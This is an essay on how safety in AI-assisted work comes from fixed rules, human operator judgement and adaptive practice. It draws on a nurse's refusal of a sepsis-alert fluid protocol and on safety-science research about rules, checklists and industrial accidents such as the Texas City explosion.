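# Sources of safety in AI-assisted work: fixed rules, operator judgement and adaptive practice

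## What a source of safety is, and where AI output enters the work

Hospitals, chemical plants, railways and other dangerous workplaces draw their safety from two sources: rules and technical limits worked out in advance, and the skill of the people on the spot, who deal with whatever the rules left out. Safety researchers have studied both since the 1950s and still disagree about how they relate, particularly about whether more of one means less of the other. The dispute now extends to work that relies on AI output, meaning any score, alert, draft, recommendation, piece of code or completed action that an AI system produces for the work.

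### The sepsis alert

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Schellmann (2026) reported in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that the charge nurse told Hart to take the patient to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys were failing, so she could not handle that much fluid and it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to go ahead anyway. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without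 adding fluid.

An earlier account, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025), gives a different ending, in which the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. Neither reporter gives the final diagnosis or says what happened to the patient afterwards, and the hospital would not comment.

Three separate things are at work in this episode. The first is the rule, which was the fluid protocol. Such protocols follow a standard dose. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or more than two liters for a 75-kilogram patient. The guideline panel rates the evidence for that dose as low in certainty and adds that clinicians should consider the individual patient.

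Hart's refusal was an act of operator judgement, meaning a person's decision, in one case, to accept, correct, question or reject an AI output. Such judgement need not break a rule. SEP-1, the US federal measure of how hospitals treat sepsis, has an exception for patients like this one. *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024), guidance from Quality Reporting Center, allows a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant to order less than the standard dose by documenting an accepted reason, such as renal failure. A staff nurse cannot do this. Hart's clinical reasoning counted as defiance, but the physician could have used the same reasoning to apply the exception in the ordinary way.

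Adaptive practice, the third source of safety, is a lasting way of working that people develop themselves, without a rule prescribing it. After a few cases like Hart's, a ward might get into the habit of checking any flagged patient for a dialysis catheter before hanging fluids. A similar habit has already developed across many hospitals. The 2021 sepsis guidelines gave no separate fluid advice for patients with kidney failure, and clinicians often try to avoid giving these patients the full dose, according to *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, a 2026 review.

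Whether that habit protects anyone is much less clear. The same review cites many studies in which kidney-failure patients who got the full dose did not have significantly worse outcomes than other patients. *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, a 2025 review, found no prospective study of the question. It cites a secondary analysis of a 1,341-patient trial, in which the outcomes of dialysis patients did not depend on how much fluid they received. So Hart may have prevented a serious complication, or the full dose might have done this patient no harm. A judgement, or a practice that thousands of clinicians share, can be reasonable on the evidence at the bedside and still be of unknown value.

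### Safety as a property of the whole workflow

Safety here is a property of the whole workflow, including the people, rules, equipment and AI system, so knowing whether the sepsis model was right would settle little. If the woman did have sepsis, the alert was correct, but the standard response to it may still have been dangerous for her.

Where alerts are frequent, a check that makes one patient safer can take attention from another. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Schellmann that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Each evaluation takes a nurse away from patients the staff already know are at high risk. Mitchell's figure is one nurse's estimate, and Kaiser describes its tools as rigorously tested, but the problem does not depend on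 the exact number.

A safeguard is any rule, technical limit, check or habit that stops an error from becoming harm. The fluid protocol is itself a safeguard against slow treatment. A technical limit can be built into the AI system. For example, Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes an emergency-department model that sends no alert when another condition explains the patient's data with higher confidence. Hart's examination of the patient was a check. The physician was within earshot only by luck, so the episode does not prove that the hospital's system works.

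Hart's case shows the gap between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is the work as procedures and managers describe it, which here meant a flag, a room, vital signs and fluids. Work as done is what people carry out, which here included an examination, an objection, an argument and a changed order. This gap exists in every workplace that anyone has studied closely, and safety depends a good deal on what people do when the work departs from its description.

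### Where the distinction comes from

French-speaking ergonomists were the first to study how front-line workers make up for flaws in equipment, procedures and design. Jean-Marie Faverge and Jacques Leplat began this work in the 1950s, as Eric Marsden recounts in the foreword to *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, a 2024 collection edited by Le Coze and Journé. Later ergonomists wrote of "prescribed work" and "real work", the French counterparts of work as imagined and work as done. French safety specialists also came to distinguish *sécurité réglée*, or rule-based safety, from *sécurité gérée*, or managed safety. Rule-based safety comes from foreseeing hazards and fixing in advance what workers may, must or cannot do, while managed safety relies on competent people who can handle what nobody foresaw.

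In 1996 René Amalberti, a leading French writer on the subject, called the first idea in its pure form a "dogma". This is the belief that stating the rule secures safety, so any departure from it must be a fault. The sociologist Gilbert de Terssac took up the phrase in a study of the AZF fertilizer plant in Toulouse, which an explosion destroyed in September 2001. *De la sécurité affichée à la sécurité effective* (de Terssac, 2013) draws on interviews with about thirty employees to distinguish displayed safety, the official rules, from effective safety, which combines those rules with unwritten "rules of use" that the workforce develops and comes to treat as binding.

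De Terssac's most everyday example is helmets. In one workshop, where it was 40 degrees at the control desks, the men mostly left their helmets off at night when no other work was going on, and wore them by day when somebody was altering equipment overhead. Supervisors did not punish them, because local custom forbade it, and a safety officer recalled that getting helmets accepted took three years. De Terssac does not romanticize any of this. The plant exploded even though it had both official rules and rules of use.

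English-language research has terms similar to this pair. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation with resilience. Marsden's institution, the Foundation for an Industrial Safety Culture in Toulouse, chose to translate the pair as "compliance and initiative". Morel, Amalberti and Chauvin (2008) wrote of "constrained" and "self-managed" safety in *Articulating differences between safety and resilience*.

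The definitions of managed safety differ in scope. Amalberti, in *Professionals, experts, and super experts*, limits it to intelligent action where no procedure exists for the situation. Marsden, Perinet and Pariès, in *Articulation between compliance and initiative in safety management*, include any appropriate response by competent front-line workers to conditions as they arise. Besnard (2016), in *Unsafe compliance or non-compliant safety?*, also uses a broader definition, which includes an operator stretching an existing procedure to cover a new case. Hart had a procedure, but it fitted the patient badly, so only the broader definition covers that refusal. That definition is also more useful for AI-assisted work, where a procedure often exists but fits the situation badly. "Adaptive safety" is a plainer English name for managed safety in this broader sense.

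### Four ways AI output enters the work

The best-described examples come from hospitals, but other industries use AI too. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, collected about 250 cases from the industries it oversees. The cases range from decision support in maintenance to writing training material and controlling vehicles and machinery, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. Whittaker (2025), in *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*, notes that they come from self-reported survey answers and include potential as well as current uses. They therefore show the variety of uses better than how common each one is. For safety, the industry matters less than how the output is used. It can advise a person, draft something for a person to finish, sort the cases that people will see,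 or act directly.

Advice leaves the most room for checking because the person can compare the output with the patient, pump or pipe it concerns. Hart, for example, could look under the woman's collarbone. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at Berkeley, points out that a model working from medical records has no access to how a patient walks or answers questions, so the clinician's evidence is partly independent of the model's. Checking is harder when the advice comes without reasons. At UC Davis Health, nurses on a bone marrow transplant unit tried the BioButton, a chest sensor whose alerts flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that she often followed up on alarms without finding a problem, and the hospital dropped the device after about a year. A missed alert is even harder to catch, since it gives nobody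 a reason to look.

How much of an AI draft a person can check depends on what they already know. A doctor can compare an AI-written note of a visit with their own memory of it. A staff member reading an AI summary of a stranger's medical records can judge whether it is coherent, but has to open the records to learn what it omits. Perrone found such summaries in use before surgery at an Arkansas hospital. Careful checking also uses up the time the draft was meant to save, which may not be much. In studies of AI note-taking, the saving ranged from nothing to 22 minutes a day.

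When an AI system sorts cases, its errors may be in the ones staff have not yet examined. If a system reorders an emergency-room queue, a patient wrongly placed near the bottom is in danger and may be examined last, however thoroughly staff examine the patient at the top. Some sorting errors are invisible in any single case. Obermeyer found that some patient-care algorithms were racially biased, a fault that people can detect by comparing groups of patients.

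When an AI system can take actions, people can set limits beforehand on what it may do and read the record afterwards. While it is acting, they can help only if they notice a problem in time and have a way to stop it. Such systems can adjust a patient's oxygen flow, and a pilot project in Utah uses one to renew prescriptions. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent named Sofiya phones patients before heart procedures. The head of the unit credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, testified that nurses must still check its work. Schellmann does not report whether the 200 hours account for the time spent checking.

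These categories describe an output's place in a workflow, and a rule can move an output from one category to another. The Nevada alert was formally advice, but the protocol attached an order to it, so by the time it reached Hart it worked almost like an action he had to block.

### Why learned systems strain written procedures

A written procedure for using a machine depends on its author knowing roughly what the machine will produce, being able to list the ways it fails, and being able to give the worker a sign of each failure. Deep learning makes all three harder. Marsden and Steyer (2025), in *AI and safety management*, name three properties of large neural networks that put them beyond the assurance methods engineers use for conventional software: nobody can readily see how they reach a result, the same input can give different outputs, and they can change as they learn from new data.

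Not every system has all three. A hospital risk score may be a fixed formula that always gives the same number for the same case, whereas a language model that writes notes or carries out tasks can word the same case differently on each run. Even a fixed model changes when its maker replaces it. Many US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than Epic had suggested in its marketing. Epic cites studies in which the model improved outcomes, and has since released a second version that it claims performs better. What nurses had learned about when to distrust the old version may not hold for the new one.

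Listing the errors in advance is harder. A learned model's faults lie in combinations of circumstances that its training data covered badly, and there are too many of these to write down, whereas engineers can trace a conventional program's faults to particular lines of code. The dialysis exception is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, but the next one may involve a drug, a device or a recording error that no protocol committee has discussed.

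Wrong AI output can look the same as correct output, whereas a broken gauge often looks broken. A sepsis flag for a patient who should not have the usual fluids looks exactly like a flag for a patient who should, and a fluent note with an invented symptom reads as smoothly as a true one. Beebe complained to Perrone of being unable to tell accurate alerts from false ones because there were so many false ones. A procedure requiring staff to override the system when it is wrong does not help them recognise when it is wrong, which is the difficult part.

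Rules are still useful, because an organization can write them for the response to the output rather than for the output itself. They can require that a clinician examine the patient before treating, that the agent never exceed a given dose, or that a second person read the draft. Such rules apply whatever the model produces, but they take time on every case, including the large majority in which the output was fine.

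### Three views

Advocates of rules and built-in limits hold that safety comes mainly from foresight. They argue that people tire, hurry and differ from one another, and that a good rule protects patients even when the least skilled nurse is working on the worst night. Sepsis Alliance's *Protect SEP-1* defends the federal measure on these grounds, arguing that a standard procedure with built-in provisions for exceptions serves most patients best. Advocates of skilled adaptation reply that rules never cover everything that happens in real work, and that organizations stay safe because competent people handle what the rules miss. They would put their effort into expertise, time and the authority to say no.

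The third view, constructed safety, treats the other two as parts of one process. Safety develops when people write and revise rules from knowledge of real work, and when those rules shape practice. *Developmental approach of safety in ergonomics/human factors* (Galey, Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) brings together fifteen years of research along these lines. SEP-1 is a small example. It once required the full fluid dose, but the federal agency in charge changed the specification for 2022 after many clinicians objected that this could harm patients with heart or kidney failure (ACDIS, *SEP-1 adapts to volume concerns*).

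The sharpest disagreement is over whether the two kinds of safety trade off against each other. Morel and colleagues put 34 fishing skippers through a simulated campaign and concluded that making a system safer always increases constrained safety and reduces self-managed safety. Some writers go further and treat total safety as the sum of the two. Marsden and colleagues reject the idea that increasing one must reduce the other, and think the two can reinforce each other. Writers also disagree about how many of an AI system's errors anyone can foresee, and about whether a departure from a rule is a fault to correct or information about the rule. These disagreements depend on an empirical question that the older literature could not settle for AI, which is how often people catch a wrong output, given their well-documented tendency to follow a machine even against other evidence.

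People holding each view would have responded differently at the Nevada hospital the next morning. A believer in rules would add a dialysis exception to the protocol, or program the alert to check for one. A believer in adaptation would make sure that the next nurse who objects is heard even if no physician is nearby. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, campaigns for a similar measure that would protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice. Someone who sees safety as constructed would have Hart, the charge nurse and the physician rewrite the protocol together, and would expect to rewrite it again.

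## The case for rules and built-in limits

If the Nevada hospital had added a dialysis exception to its sepsis protocol the morning after Hart's refusal, the next nurse could have protected a similar patient without Hart's knowledge of kidney failure or Hart's nerve. Defenders of rules value them mainly because, once somebody has noticed a danger and a rule covers it, the hospital no longer depends on having an equally alert person in the room.

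### How a rule produces safety

Some rules pass on the lessons of an accident to people who did not experience it. Andrew Hopkins, in *Why ‘safety cultures’ don’t work*, describes how Shell links each of its basic requirements for preventing major accidents to a particular disaster. The requirement on where a site may put portable buildings refers to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Another calls for emergency shutdown valves on the pipes that feed an offshore platform. On Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that burned in 1988, fuel from another platform fed the fire for hours.

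Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books about Texas City and the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout, doubts that workers could learn such things from experience. Major accidents are so rare that almost nobody has been through one. A drilling crew that relies on one well barrier instead of the standard two or three will find that one has always been enough. Safety researchers call the result drift. Practice gradually moves away from the rules, and each step seems safe because the last one did no harm.

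A rule can also let a hurried person act without having to decide what to do. Pilots in an emergency may have twenty seconds before a crash, too little time to reason from first principles about a machine that few engineers understand as a whole. They therefore learn procedures in advance, as the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson points out in *Safety-III*, a paper on health care and other complex systems. She adds that pilots must try something else if the procedure fails, and that airlines depend on them to do so.

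People who follow the same rules can predict one another's actions, even if they never meet. *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) describes a case where this predictability is lost. When an operation starts and ends far behind schedule, the operating team can adjust, but the ward waiting for the patient may be unprepared.

Rules also let an auditor count breaches. Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a set distance apart. If that distance is two miles and two planes come within a mile and a half, controllers record a "breakdown of separation" and study it closely, although the planes are still a long way from colliding. Without the required distance, the same event would just be two planes passing. Hopkins would like drilling companies to treat well kicks, in which a crew temporarily loses control of a well, just as seriously.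 A month before the Gulf of Mexico blowout, the crew took about half an hour to recognize a kick.

### Asking for behaviour and blocking the unsafe act

All these rules depend on people following them, and people can forget or refuse. A technical limit makes the unsafe act impossible. For example, a hospital patient may have separate lines for drugs, oxygen and liquid food. If every line has the same connector, a tired nurse can attach one to the wrong place. A policy on checking the lines will make this mistake rarer, while connectors that do not fit each other will prevent it.

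Leveson's order of preference follows from this. Engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce how often it occurs if they cannot eliminate it, and limit the damage only as a last resort. The safest design usually combines prevention with a way to reverse the error. Eliminating a hazard can mean giving up universal connectors, which are cheaper and more convenient.

Technical limits are also rigid, and will block a good decision as well as a bad one unless their designers foresaw the exception. Cockpit doors, for example, lock to keep attackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into a mountain. The captain knew something was wrong but could not get back in. Leveson still thinks the lock is right, because attackers are a more likely danger than a suicidal pilot.

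Organizations often rely on rules for AI when they could build in limits. In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla emphasized that drivers had to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. US investigators found that the car's design nevertheless let drivers disengage for long periods, and that the system could not identify a truck crossing its path. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the maker should either ensure that the system can detect such predictable hazards or restrict it to situations where its errors cannot cause harm.

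Dobbe also explains why the limit should be outside the model. Training makes good outputs more probable, which lowers the chance of a dangerous output but doesn't rule it out. A separate mechanism that refuses any dose above a maximum works regardless of how the model arrived at the number. It will not catch a dose that is below the maximum but still wrong for the patient.

### Hopkins and the trailer at Texas City

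Hopkins defended rules in response to a shift in the regulation of hazardous industries, where companies and regulators had moved from fixed requirements towards risk management. Under risk management, people weigh the dangers of each case and choose suitable precautions. In *Risk-management and rule-compliance*, Hopkins argues that the two approaches are complementary, but that risk management gives very little guidance to the person who finally has to act. He therefore argues that organizations should turn their risk assessments into rules for that person wherever they can. He extends the argument to design and investment decisions, though he grants that this is more controversial. The trade site AMSJ, in *Rules*, summarizes his view as being that the pendulum has swung too far towards risk management.

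Hopkins's main example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Operators overfilled a distillation column while starting up a unit, and flammable liquid spilled from a vent, formed a cloud and exploded. All 15 people killed were in wooden trailers that BP had allowed near the unit. Hopkins argues that the refinery failed to learn partly because it treated such matters too much as risk management and too little as compliance with rules.

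Webb (2009), in *Prescription*, tests this claim on the trailer where most of the victims were. The refinery's checklist for siting trailers required a specialist to analyse the risk if a trailer would be less than 350 feet from any process unit. The team that met to approve this trailer correctly recorded that it would be too close, but never requested the analysis because its leader mistook a different form for it. Nobody from the unit that later exploded attended the meeting. When the team discussed safety, it worried that a forklift truck from a nearby warehouse might hit a pedestrian.

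The trailer stood less than 150 feet from the unit. On the day of the explosion, 22 people were in it, and 11 died. Webb, who worked for the chemical company Basell, estimates that five or six would probably have died even at 350 feet. The analysis the team skipped would not have helped either, because the company's method would have predicted no deaths. Webb concludes that the team was relying on the procedure when it should have been managing the risk, and he warns against depending on prescriptive rules.

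Webb's own figures support Hopkins more than that conclusion suggests. A flat ban on occupied trailers within 350 feet might have saved about half the people who died in this accident, and anyone could have enforced it with a tape measure. BP instead had a number that triggered a further assessment, and it was buried in several similar-looking forms. That counts against complicated rules, and against rules that leave the decision to a busy team. Webb is right, though, that the distance itself was too short. The rule rested on a bad assumption about how trailers behave in a blast, and people who follow a rule repeat such mistakes as reliably as they apply the lessons of past accidents.

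Hopkins is not troubled by the complaint that people resent rules they find pointless. He recalls that most people once thought seatbelt wearers were fussy. When many countries made belts compulsory, drivers grumbled but complied, and in time they came to believe in them. He recommends that companies monitor people's behaviour and worry less about their attitudes. Seatbelts are a favourable example for his case, since they are almost always useful and take a second to fasten, while many workplace rules take longer to follow and help less often.

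### What very safe industries gave up

In 2005, Amalberti and his colleagues compared health care with aviation, nuclear power, road transport and other industries, and asked what the safest had accepted that the rest had not. They identified five barriers to becoming that safe. To overcome them, an industry has to limit how far people may push performance, reduce professional autonomy, make its practitioners interchangeable, have senior leaders settle conflicts between safety measures, and simplify.

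Where experts push performance without limits and decide for themselves, the chance of a fatal event approaches 1 in 100 for each exposure. Climbers who have reached more than three of the 8,000-metre Himalayan summits face a risk of death above 1 in 30, and the most ambitious heart operations on children carry similar risks. The risk is near 1 in 10,000 for surgery as a whole, and below 1 in a million for civil aviation, nuclear power and European railways. Amalberti and colleagues stress that people in the riskiest fields are often extremely competent, and that their skill leads them to attempt more.

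Their third barrier, the "equivalent actor", is the least comfortable for professionals. Airline passengers do not mind a last-minute change of captain, because they assume any captain will fly the plane in much the same way. Patients feel similarly about anaesthetists, yet many choose their surgeon by name. The paper links this difference to safety, since anaesthesia kills about one healthy patient in a million and surgery is roughly a hundred times as dangerous.

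That comparison is weaker than it looks because the anaesthesia figure covers only healthy patients, while the surgical figure covers patients of all kinds, and surgery is dangerous whoever performs it. The wider ranking has a similar problem, because aviation and emergency surgery differ in far more than the freedom they allow their experts. Amalberti and colleagues admit that the rates come from uneven data, and they rely on the order of industries rather than on exact values. Their evidence shows that very safe industries restrict discretion, but it cannot show how much of their safety comes from the restriction.

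They also acknowledge the costs of rules. Restrictions on blood donation cut the transmission of HIV and hepatitis viruses about tenfold, but left fewer donors to supply blood in an emergency. Standardization needs stable conditions, which exist in pharmacy, radiology and planned anaesthesia but seldom in intensive care or emergency surgery. An AI tool in a radiology department therefore enters work that already suits rules quite well, unlike the sepsis alert in Hart's emergency department. As an industry becomes safer and the public less forgiving, professionals may also impose rules on their colleagues mainly to protect themselves from blame.

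### Safety as the enforcement of constraints

Leveson agrees that organizations should design safety in advance, but treats it as a problem of control. She defines safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. Designers identify these states, turn each one into a constraint on how the system may behave, and make sure that someone or something enforces it, whether a valve, a program, a nurse, a manager or a regulator.

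Enforcement depends on feedback. A physician prescribes a treatment, sees how the patient responds and changes the treatment if necessary. Whoever or whatever is in control acts on the process, learns what happened and acts again. Dobbe, who applies Leveson's ideas to AI, lists four conditions for this to work:

- The controller has a goal, including the constraints it must enforce.
- It can affect the state of the system.
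- It can find out what that state is.
- It has an adequate model of the process, and a human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

Hart had the goal, the observation and the model, but as a staff nurse could only refuse the treatment, not order a smaller dose. An engineer following Leveson would ask why the person with the best information had no legitimate way to use it.

Leveson describes a hospital case in which nobody broke a rule. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, because similar patients had never needed it. This new kind of operation did require it, but nobody had told the nurse. The doctor's handoff did not cover it, the electronic record did not show whose job it was, and everyone assumed somebody else had done it. A conventional investigation would have called the nurse's omission the root cause. Leveson instead uses a method that identifies a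 missing constraint, with no one responsible for it and no feedback to reveal the gap. The hospital carried out that kind of investigation only after the third such incident.

She calls this approach Safety-III to contrast it with Safety-II, Erik Hollnagel's proposal that organizations should study how work usually goes right. She argues that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing more toxic waste. She also rejects Hollnagel's description of the traditional approach, which he labels Safety-I, as reactive and based on distrust of people. She replies that engineers have tried to prevent accidents for at least a century, and that they keep humans in systems because humans can deal with the unexpected.

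Her most important objection is that past success is a poor guide to safety. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in operators' habits led to a massive overdose. Each uneventful treatment had made the machine look safer, although it was no safer than before. This reasoning, like Hopkins's, fits rare disasters best. Wrong AI outputs can be common, and a nurse who gets several false alerts in a shift can learn a lot from them if somebody finds out which alerts were false. When the system misses a case of sepsis, staff may find out late or never.

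Leveson is just as critical of high-reliability theory, which looks for the habits shared by organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents. In her view, it confuses reliability with safety. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but it is less safe in the mall. She claims that organizations that strictly followed the theory's principles have had some of the worst accidents of the past thirty years, and cites Texas City and the Gulf of Mexico blowout.

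Hopkins reads the same disasters differently. He thinks air traffic control comes close to the high-reliability ideal, while oil and gas companies have hardly begun to move towards it. Before the blowout, BP's safety experts had little power and answered to commercial managers. He and Leveson may mean different things by following the principles, since a company can adopt the vocabulary without the practice. Leveson's positive evidence is also limited. She credits system safety engineering for aviation's record, but aviation changed in many ways at once, and she describes the first applications of Safety-III in health care only as promising.

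### Checklists on paper and in use

Hospital checklists offer a more direct test because researchers have measured their effects. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues worked with 108 intensive care units in Michigan to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the catheters that run into large veins (*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, 2006). Clinicians had to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

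The project had no control group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The list was also only one of several changes. Units stocked a cart with the necessary supplies, staff could stop a colleague who skipped a step, and teams regularly received their own infection rates. In Leveson's terms, Michigan had a constraint, people who could enforce it, and feedback.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals, from Toronto and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania, and published the results as *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death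 rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the rate of major complications from 11 to 7 percent. The study was a before-and-after comparison in hospitals that had agreed to take part and knew that researchers were watching. Even so, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose only from 34 to 57 percent.

Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals adopted them, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

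Checklists may still save lives, because the Ontario result's margin of error runs from a reduction of a fifth in the odds of death to a slight increase. But the result rules out anything like the near-halving in the pilot. Ontario's patients also started with less than half the pilot's death rate, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

In an editorial called *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), the surgeon Lucian Leape offered a simpler explanation: Ontario's surgical teams had probably not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but a ticked box does not show that anyone stopped to confirm the patient's allergies. His explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it because nobody observed the operations. It is also a convenient defence, since advocates can explain any disappointing result by saying that people did not follow the rule properly. To test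 it, researchers would have to watch teams and compare outcomes when they carry out the steps with outcomes when they only tick the boxes.

The existence of a rule is weak evidence that it protects anyone, and reported compliance is only slightly better evidence. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, describes a similar problem with safety cases, the documents in which operators of dangerous equipment argue to a regulator that they have its hazards under control. The British air force prepared and internally approved a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but the document missed the hazards that brought down a Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006. Hopkins concludes that safety cases work only if competent outsiders challenge them and then visit the site to check whether the listed controls work.

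### Rules that need interpreting

Critics of this view object, more basically, that no rule settles which cases it covers. Somebody has to decide whether a particular patient or trailer is the kind the rule is about, and a second rule for making that decision would also need interpreting. In its official report on the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the unit's startup procedures had not reflected actual practice.

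Advocates of rules can accept all this and answer that it calls for better rules and design. Some rules, like a minimum distance in feet, need almost no interpretation, and a physical limit, like a connector that does not fit, needs none. Where cases vary too much for this, a rule can instead name who decides and on what grounds, as the federal sepsis measure does for patients with renal failure. Leveson wants organizations to train people to judge when a procedure applies, and to design systems that stay safe when someone judges wrongly.

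Hopkins would add a general legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which applies even where no specific rule does. After Texas City, US regulators wanted the refinery's existing relief valves to meet an industry standard. BP's lawyers replied that the standard was only a recommended practice and that most refineries did not meet it either. Hopkins argues that such technicalities would not help a company under a general duty, because the duty would require it to do everything reasonable.

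"Reasonably practicable" is itself very open to interpretation, as Hopkins acknowledges. So the reply still relies on judgement, but moves much of it from the nurse or operator to designers, regulators and courts, who have more time and can look at many cases together. That is a real gain for decisions made under pressure about known hazards. But these people are further from the work and may not know when a rule no longer fits.

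In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys review research on workplace safety rules. They contrast a top-down view, in which rules are fixed limits and violations are faults to suppress, with one in which competent workers adapt rules to varied situations. They propose making monitoring and revision central to managing rules. The Texas City refinery had a chance to revise a rule in 1995, ten years before the explosion. The company's siting method allowed trailers closer to a possible blast than sturdier buildings, on the theory that a trailer would roll with it. A summer student applying the method at the refinery pointed out that its trailers were tied down against hurricanes and could not roll, but apparently nobody acted on the comment.

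## The case for skilled adaptation

The student at Texas City had noticed something that the siting method did not account for. People close to a job often know such things, and advocates of skilled adaptation think this knowledge keeps dangerous work safe on ordinary days as well as in emergencies. They would keep procedures, but they regard them as tools whose value depends on the skill of the person using them.

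### Two models of a procedure

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), Sidney Dekker, a human-factors researcher then working in Sweden, describes two models of how procedures produce safety and argues for the second. Organizations usually rely on one of the two without stating it.

| | Procedures as rules to follow | Procedures as resources for action |
|---|---|---|
| What a procedure is | The best-considered, and so the safest, way to do the job | An aid that cannot cover every circumstance or settle when it applies |
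| What using it takes | Mostly simple if-then thinking | Skill and thought |
| Where safety comes from | People following procedures | People judging when and how to adapt them, and when not to |
| How to make work safer | Teach the procedures and enforce them | Find out why practice differs from procedure, and help people adapt well |

The checklist that pilots complete before landing illustrates the second model. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the landing gear and setting the flaps. A computer could carry them out, but when Dekker wrote, no airliner had fully automated the list. Approaches differ in timing and workload, so the crew has to fit the items around its other tasks.

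One of Dekker's four arguments against equating safety with compliance concerns the evidence from accidents. A study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that flights that end safely may contain just as many deviations, and that nobody investigates those flights. This objection removes a common argument for compliance, but it does not show that deviations are harmless. Researchers would have to count deviations on both safe flights and accident flights to show that.

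Another argument comes from work-to-rule disputes, in which employees disrupt a workplace by doing exactly what the rules require. Airline mechanics face a milder version of this problem. A plane with a long list of faults may have to leave again within half an hour, and it may be parked far from the right tools and parts. Supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they finished the job despite the shortages. They teach one another their methods and keep unofficial notes, and the airline values the most skilful of them without acknowledging how they work. The timetable in this example clearly depends on adaptation, but Dekker does not settle whether adaptation makes the aircraft any safer.

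One bold claim for skilled adaptation is that some very dangerous work stays safe without written procedures. Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s, when crews were taking on heavier and more capable aircraft. Rochlin's group called the ship in operation "the only reliable manual". No book explained how to fit the new planes into existing routines, and the crews could practise only at sea.

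These studies helped to found high-reliability theory, the school that Leveson accuses of confusing reliability with safety. They also answered a pessimistic argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow. He argued that systems in which faults spread quickly need central control, while systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways need control by the people on the spot. He thought that no organization could do both at once, so a system with both features would sooner or later have an accident. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) summarizes the high-reliability reply, which is that leaders set the terms for decisions and let people on the spot make them, with authority shifting further towards those people in a crisis. Colleagues also step in when someone misses a task.

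The carriers are weaker evidence than they seem. The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, and studying only successes cannot show that less successful organizations lacked the same habits. Dekker finds the same flaw in research on accidents alone. The crews also had routines, even if unwritten, much like the rules of use de Terssac found at the Toulouse plant.

Finally, Dekker argues that following a procedure can kill people. In the Mann Gulch wildfire of 1949, the firefighters who died had followed their organization's instruction to carry their tools everywhere. A defender of rules could add an exception telling crews to drop their tools when they have to run. That would help the next crew, but someone at the fire would still have to recognize when to run.

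### The double bind and the Halifax crash

A person who faces an unexpected situation can go wrong in two ways. If they follow the procedure despite signs that it does not fit, and people get hurt, others will blame them for being inflexible. If they depart from it without knowing enough, and that goes badly, others will blame them for not complying. Dekker, drawing on work by David Woods and Lawrence Shattuck, calls this a double bind.

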